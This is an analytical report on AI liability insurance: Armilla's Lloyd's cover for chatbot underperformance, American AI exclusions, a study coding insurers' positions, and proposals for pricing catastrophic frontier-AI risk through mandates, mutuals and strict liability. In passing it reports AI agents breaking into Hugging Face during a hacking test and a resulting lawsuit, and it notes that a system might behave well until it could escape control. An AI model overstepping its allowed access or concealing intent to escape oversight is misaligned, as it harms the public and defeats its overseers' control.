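Armilla evaluates a model before insuring it, and Lloyd's presents these evaluations and audits as the basis of its underwriting. After a loss, they also help to establish what performance the buyer could expect. The Financial Times' *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy could pay out after such a fall, but an error alone would not trigger it.

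If that chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, it gives 500 wrong answers at the start and 1,500 after the decline. The original 500 are an expected part of using it, so an insurer would have good reason to leave those losses with the buyer. But a client who loses money through one of the 500 can still sue. After the decline, nobody can tell whether a particular mistake is one of the 1,000 extra ones, so the test has to be based on the system's overall record, even though the lawsuit is about a single answer.

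A random sample of 200 answers is enough to detect a ten-point fall in accuracy, from 95% to 85%. The standard error, which is the typical sampling error in the measured accuracy, is about 1.5 percentage points when the true figure is 95% and 2.5 points when it is 85%. A measured fall to 93% could easily be chance, although a real fall of that size would mean 200 more wrong answers a month. Accuracy can also drop because customers ask harder questions while the model stays the same, and the two sides would need to have agreed whether that counts.

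It is unclear how strictly the policy applies this test. Armilla (2025) describes the trigger more broadly, as a failure to perform as intended, including critical errors, hallucinations or inaccuracies that lead to damages. One bad answer might qualify. But according to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, Armilla said the policy would have applied to Air Canada's chatbot if its performance had fallen significantly below expectations. Neither company's announcement includes the policy wording, a list of exclusions or a price, so a buyer would have to settle the point in the contract. The airline's loss was too small to insure anyway, because the tribunal awarded roughly C$800 and a commercial policy's excess would normally be far larger. Insurance becomes useful when a chatbot gives thousands of people the same wrong answer, provided the policy treats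 their claims as one loss with one excess.

Armilla raised its maximum limit to $25 million in January 2026. Leung and colleagues list Axis Capital and Chaucer as insurers behind the product. Vanguard AI, which combines Armilla's AI cover with Chaucer's cyber insurance, launched on 10 February 2026, according to AgentInsured's *The Lloyd's Market and AI Liability*, a page on a little-known website. With the combined product, buyers would have less reason to fear that the cyber insurer and the AI insurer would each tell them to claim from the other.

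Armilla has published no premium or claims figures, so outsiders can't judge whether the policy is profitable or how often it pays. Leung and colleagues found no published record of how losses had developed for any of the affirmative products they studied. They cite a companion study that compared insurance cover with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, which caused none of the incidents, while only three claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift cover may still be useful, because a chatbot that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news and its owner has reason to keep quiet. But the comparison suggests that insurers have so far chosen risks they can measure over those that most often reach the public record.

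### Other cover, and the American exclusions

Other insurers at Lloyd's have chosen different parts of the problem.

| Provider | AI losses it offers to insure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, with Chaucer and others | Liability when an AI system underperforms | Launched April 2025; limit up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| Testudo | Liability for harm from generative AI, mainly for mid-sized companies | Began underwriting January 2026; AgentInsured gives a limit of $9.25 million |
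| Apollo's syndicate 1971 | Liability for autonomous vehicles and AI agents | Announced a programme for Uber with the broker Marsh in March 2026 |
| Beazley | Third-party claims over biased algorithms, among others | Already offered affirmative AI cover when CFC launched its own |
| CFC | AI cover within an intellectual property policy | Launched September 2026 |

McGee (2026) reported the most recent of these in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*. Testudo's chief executive told S&P Global that traditional insurers were already paying claims for generative AI, "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". His company sells an alternative, but his account fits what underwriters told the Lloyd's Market Association about their lack of information. Despite the new products, Ropes & Gray found that specialist insurers, particularly at Lloyd's, often still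 decline risks from large language models because they can't predict those risks well enough to price them.

American insurers have done more to exclude AI losses. Verisk, whose standard forms many of them use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Fenwick explains that one of these removes cover for bodily injury, so an insurer could use it to reject a claim over the hardware shop's chatbot. W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefits.

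Hopkins showed Lloyd's underwriters the text of one absolute exclusion, without naming the insurer. The exclusion removes cover for any claim arising out of the actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". It specifically lists promises made by a chatbot, which would exclude the accountancy firm's claim, and a policyholder's failure to spot content that somebody else made with AI. A company that used no AI itself could lose its cover because a fraudster had used it.

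Few policyholders may ever see a clause this broad. Ropes & Gray notes that American insurers must file an exclusion with state regulators before using it, that they often file broader wording than they intend to use, and that several have said they have no current plans to apply theirs. An insurer can still add a filed exclusion at the next renewal, leaving the customer little time to find another insurer. Instead of excluding AI losses, some insurers have set a lower limit for them within an existing policy.

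### Counting what insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats, from hallucination to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which makes 1,430 combinations. Three people coded each combination from public material, using AI models to help find sources. They found no public position in 969 combinations, usually because the product had nothing to do with the threat. The other 461 divided as follows.

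| Position | Combinations | Share of 461 |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer claims to cover the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| The policy is silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| The insurer excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |

The first figure is an upper bound because the coders recorded a threat as covered if an insurer's web page listed it as covered, even if they had not seen the contract. Armilla's policy, for example, counts as covering hallucinations because its publicity names them, but it might not pay for a single hallucination from a chatbot that is performing as expected. Contracts add conditions and exclusions that publicity omits, so checking the wording would remove combinations from the first row and add few.

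The figures also do not measure how much insurance is on sale, because a specialist product with a handful of customers counts as much as a standard form available to insurers across the United States. The study includes 14 affirmative products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions, and a different selection would give different percentages.

The results also depend on coding decisions. The coders recorded Verisk's exclusions as applying to only three threats, against 39 for Berkley's, although they acknowledged that Verisk's wording, read literally, would exclude far more. If they had given Verisk 39 too, and the extra 36 combinations had previously shown no position, the excluded share would rise to 25.6% and the share with claimed cover would fall to 48.9%. The study is good evidence that insurers are moving in opposite directions, but it can't show that a typical business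 is more likely than not to have cover.

### Waiting for a large loss

In autumn 2026, several people in the insurance industry expected losses to force insurers to settle how their policies treat AI. *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* (Swift, 2026) reported the view that insurers need to define AI better and that existing products will probably absorb a few large losses first. In November, Chris Jones, who heads the International Underwriting Association, a body for London insurers outside Lloyd's, wrote about the gaps that AI was exposing in existing cover (*How AI is testing insurance cover and claims handling*, Jones, 2026).

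Neil Kessler, who runs the American insurance distributor CRC Specialty, thinks it may take real losses to persuade businesses to buy AI cover. He told Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, that businesses recognise the risk but have yet to have the harder discussion about what they could lose and what they can afford to spend.

People who sell insurance have an interest in predicting losses, and the underwriters in the Lloyd's Market Association's survey were only modestly worried. But in cyber insurance, Lloyd's did not issue its mandate until two years after NotPetya. If AI follows the same course, the first large losses will fall on syndicates that never charged for the risk and on customers who discover an exclusion when they claim.

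## Can insurers price frontier AI risk and make developers safer?

A chatbot that misstates tax law might cost a client £300,000. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, warn of far worse harms, including bioterrorism and systems that escape their makers' control. Supporters of "regulation by insurance", as academics call it, hope insurers could make such disasters less likely as well as help pay for them.

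Whether premiums can reflect the risk a developer poses is a separate question from whether developers cause less harm once they buy insurance. An insurer that based premiums only on a developer's size might collect enough to pay its claims, but developers couldn't lower their premiums by being careful. Another insurer might require a safeguard that prevents an accident, but still go bankrupt because it charged too little for the accidents that remained.

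### When insurance reduces harm

Whether insurance reduces harm depends on what the developer would have done without it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) models that comparison. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could gain from its wider use but did not fund the research.

The model's baseline is the precautions that a rational, fully informed firm would take if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. Real firms often take fewer. Insurance further weakens their incentive to take precautions, through moral hazard. The insurer can counter this by inspecting the firm, charging more for risky behaviour, leaving the firm to bear part of each loss, or refusing cover until it adopts a safeguard. If these efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard adds, insurance has a net regulatory effect.

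A hypothetical developer's models cause $100 million of expected harm a year. Once insured, the developer tests less, and expected harm rises to $120 million. If the insurer's conditions then prevent $35 million of harm, expected harm falls to $85 million, and the net regulatory effect is $15 million. If the conditions prevent only $10 million, expected harm is $110 million, so the public is less safe than if the developer had never bought a policy, even though the conditions helped.

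Insurers therefore have most to offer where firms were careless to begin with. Trout thinks frontier developers are careless because they are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, and because a company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its rivals. One bad accident could also turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, yet each developer would rather the others paid to prevent it. An insurer that covered all of them would gain from research that no single developer wants to fund.

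The best evidence for this pattern comes from pollution insurance. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while insurance against catastrophic spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. But inspectors know how to check a tank for corrosion, and nobody has a comparable checklist for a frontier model.

### What a catastrophe premium means

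Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of a policy's limit. In conversations about catastrophic AI cover, insurers suggested about 6% to 10%. The last column below shows how often a total loss could happen before the insurer lost money, ignoring expenses and smaller claims.

| Cover | Premium, as a share of the limit | Premium on a $500 million limit | Break-even frequency of a total loss |
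|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $250,000 to $2.5 million | Once in 2,000 to 200 years |
| Catastrophic AI | 6% to 10% | $30 million to $50 million | Once in about 17 to 10 years |

An insurer might charge 10% of the limit to cover an AI catastrophe even if it expects one far less than once a decade, because the premium must also pay investors for the capital behind the policy. If an insurer puts the annual chance of a total loss on a $500 million policy at 1%, its expected claim is $5 million a year, but it must have the full $500 million available. If the customer pays $50 million, investors have to put up the other $450 million, and if they want a 10% return for risking it, they need $45 million a year. Adding the expected claim brings the premium to $50 million. An insurer with many unrelated policies could back several of them with the same capital and charge less,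 but policies against AI catastrophe might all pay out together.

Trout expects the supply of cover to fail much above $500 million. Higher premiums might not help, because insurers limit how much they can lose in one event.

Insurers have a mixed record with other rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while an official American study had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But unless the 1981 study subtracted the part of the premium that covers the cost of capital, the insurers may have expected fewer accidents than it inferred. They also covered only part of the risk. After inflation, the American nuclear pool offers little more cover than it did in 1957.

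Cyber insurers also stayed profitable through NotPetya. In 2017 they paid out about 32% of premiums in claims, although their policies excluded or limited many of the worst events. Claims then surged in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, when staff working from home were easier to attack. Schwarcz and Wolff, two critics of regulation by insurance, say ransomware claims surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020. If the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can't fully explain it.

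During the pandemic, life insurers coped because they had modelled pandemics for years. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some lost in court because the exclusions they relied on failed. Insurers handled terrorism worse. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold.

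Trout concludes that insurers price dangers fairly well when they have considered them, even with little data, and fail when they have not. It is easier to tell in hindsight which dangers insurers had properly considered, since property insurers had heard of pandemics but still failed to price them. Frontier AI poses both kinds of danger. An underwriter can include an engineered virus in a scenario today, but few would have thought to include AI agents breaking into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Trout recommends regular exercises to search for new threats, which would let insurers consider some of them in advance.

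### One fault, thousands of claims

Many smaller losses with a single cause can add up to a catastrophe for insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". If 10,000 employers used the same model to screen job applicants, and an update made it reject older people, claims of $1 million against each employer would total $10 billion. Reinsurance spreads the cost, but a reinsurer that backs many of the affected insurers has to pay part of each one's losses.

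Insurers usually deal with losses that are not independent by bringing in more outside capital. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report led by AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that insurers could offer AI coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For catastrophes, it suggests a developer-owned mutual, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens.

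Under America's nuclear law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an operator's insurance pays first, then the other operators contribute, with the government as a backstop. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, reports that the AIUC-led group outlined an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, a $15 billion disaster would cost insurers $500 million and the pool $14.5 billion. A $40 billion disaster would exhaust both and leave the government to cover the remaining $19.5 billion.

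The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a reactor meltdown has a known location and operator, while a faulty model might cause damage through thousands of businesses over several months. Lawyers could spend years arguing over whether this was one event and whether it had passed the threshold for public money. Investors in a bond would raise the same questions. State support can also encourage the risks it covers. The AIUC-led report cites evidence that America's terrorism backstop created moral hazard. CSIS proposes that Congress design a backstop now but authorise it only once there are loss data to set its terms.

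### The lesson of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for whether insurers would make AI developers safer, and it is discouraging. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow, believing that insurers would spread good security practices. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but did little to improve security.

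Cyber insurers struggled partly because they lacked data. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal information, and attackers changed their methods before the records could become useful. AI incidents may be even harder to count, because a victim might never learn that an attacker used AI. Trout (2026), however, argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can test a live model by attacking it, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor, and that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires. But the broker Gallagher Re found in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier models properly, because developers restricted access to some of them and public tests had become too easy.

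Insurers also had weak evidence about which safeguards worked. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes questionnaires that cover whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, a second check at login, but not how well the company has set it up. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry. Yet insurers' demands helped make multi-factor authentication standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, and a minimum requirement can do some good even if meeting it earns no discount.

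Trout accepts that AI premiums may be just as crude, but argues that they would still slow the race. If premiums depend only on the scale of deployment, a developer pays more as it gains users but saves nothing by doing more safety testing. Discouraging reckless expansion is a real benefit if developers are deploying too much too soon, but a much smaller one than supporters of regulation by insurance usually promise.

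Competition made insurers less demanding. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection could lose the customer to a rival with a shorter form, and rivals could copy any good safeguard that an insurer had paid to discover. Trout largely agrees, and so prefers a single specialised insurer for frontier AI.

After a cyberattack, insurers supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation. Most troublingly, some of these lawyers stopped the technical experts from recording or sharing what they found, in case the victims' lawyers obtained it. Customers therefore learned less about their own failures, and insurers had worse claims records. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and making developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, so that they gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness. The precedent is workers' compensation, which made American employers liable in this way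 in the 1910s. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery may explain much of the decline.

Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger case about the current market, because most of Trout's replies depend on laws and institutions that do not yet exist. The two sides are closer on policy than their papers' titles suggest. Both want developers to disclose more about incidents and safeguards, which would help insurers or regulators.

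### Why liability has to come first

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes. If a developer would owe nothing for a disaster, its insurer would lose nothing and has no financial reason to prevent it. Comments published as the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) made this objection to a Californian proposal that treated insurance as a substitute for liability.

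American developers' liability is uncertain. A victim must usually prove negligence, or that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a criminal who bypasses a model's safeguards and uses it for a huge scam. If the developer had run the standard tests, it would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil would apply strict liability, under which people who use dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were.

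Contracts shift losses further from the developer. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year and loses $10 million to a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The hospital's insurer would want a safer model but could influence only the hospital.

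Customers can create some pressure without a change in the law. Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that after Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect customers from copyright claims, competitors soon did the same, and that smaller suppliers buy insurance to win contracts. (Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC.) But this only protects people who sign contracts, and someone who catches an engineered disease has no contract with the developer.

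Even strict liability stops adding deterrence once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A developer with $10 billion of assets and $2 billion of insurance can pay at most $12 billion, whether it causes $12 billion of harm or $500 billion. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Trout estimates that the most insurance any company can buy is about $20 billion, and judged from mid-2025 finances that Microsoft or Google's parent could absorb a loss of that size but several AI start-ups could not. Neither liability nor insurance could compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to receive the money.

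Weil proposes making developers pay for these risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the danger the developer had created. If there are on average 1,000 such near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer should pay an extra $1 billion for each near miss.

The idea depends on how common near misses are. If there are k near misses for every catastrophe, and a developer and its insurers can pay at most M, punitive damages can account for harms of up to k × M. If M is $20 billion and there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $20 trillion, more than the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is only $200 billion. Nobody knows the true ratio, and Weil concedes that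 a system clever enough to behave well until it could escape control might give no warning. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened, and the developer's experts would dispute every step.

### A mandate for the few

Ordinary insurers probably won't offer enough catastrophe cover, and developers may not want to buy it, so Trout considers a legal mandate and compares two designs for it.

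| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Risks | Mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many | None for the named catastrophes |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |

A captive is a subsidiary that insures its parent. It can be a sensible way to manage routine losses, but it cannot discipline a developer, because its managers answer to the company they would have to restrain. Trout expects that under the broad mandate, the largest developers would use captives and everyone else would buy cheap policies that exclude catastrophe. Many developers would then be insured, but the mandate would do little to make them safer.

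At the rates insurers mentioned, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, so it could have afforded the premium. The obstacle is finding an insurer. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make the insurance industry run a compulsory pool if the developers refused. Nuclear operators own a mutual, and Trout credits mutuals with most of the known cases in which insurers made an industry safer.

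A mutual of AI developers would have weaknesses. With five equal members, a $2 billion claim would cost each $400 million unless the mutual had reserves or reinsurance. Its engineers would come from competing companies that guard their methods closely. Trout also concedes that if victims have to prove negligence, a monopoly insurer may prefer to keep the industry's standards low, because courts compare a developer's conduct with normal practice. The mandate therefore needs strict liability as well. Trout would accept a cap on what developers owe, like the one nuclear operators have, but Weil thinks a cap defeats the purpose.

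Lloyd's would have a supporting role in this scheme. If the mutual kept the first $500 million of each policy, syndicates could reinsure part of the remaining $1.5 billion, and a syndicate that took 2% of that would risk $30 million. It would rely on the mutual's inspectors, much as following underwriters rely on a lead, and would need to know how many of its ordinary policies the same disaster would trigger. Competition need not prevent Lloyd's from taking a stricter role. Kidnap insurance, a speciality at Lloyd's, could easily encourage kidnappers to demand more, but Trout cites research that credits the small number of insurers in that market with keeping the problem in check, though those insurers had long experience of kidnappers.

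### The cover developers have now

OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That is 15% of Trout's proposed minimum. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. In the same filing, its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause, and that there might be no single insurer with the capacity to do so, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). The warning agrees with what insurers told Trout, although companies routinely list remote risks in a prospectus. Both developers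 have reportedly considered captives.

None of the laws that CSIS describes requires developers to carry insurance. Illinois and New York require outside audits, and Illinois also requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut will license organisations to verify AI systems, but developers can choose whether to take part. The CSIS paper recommends the Connecticut model. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the model, sponsored the paper. California's 2025 law requires large developers to disclose risks and safeguards, and caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills over 50 people.

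Courts may clarify liability before legislators do. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A ruling could clarify whether a developer is liable for what its agents do without instructions, and which precautions a court considers reasonable. Underwriters would learn a lot from either answer, and perhaps more from any internal test records that became public.

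The case could also show how OpenAI's insurers respond. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed addictive products. An insurer might make a similar argument if a plaintiff blamed an AI disaster on a developer's deliberate design choices. But a state's lawsuit is an imperfect guide to what private victims could recover. And if OpenAI settles, the court may never decide who is liable when an agent attacks without being told to.
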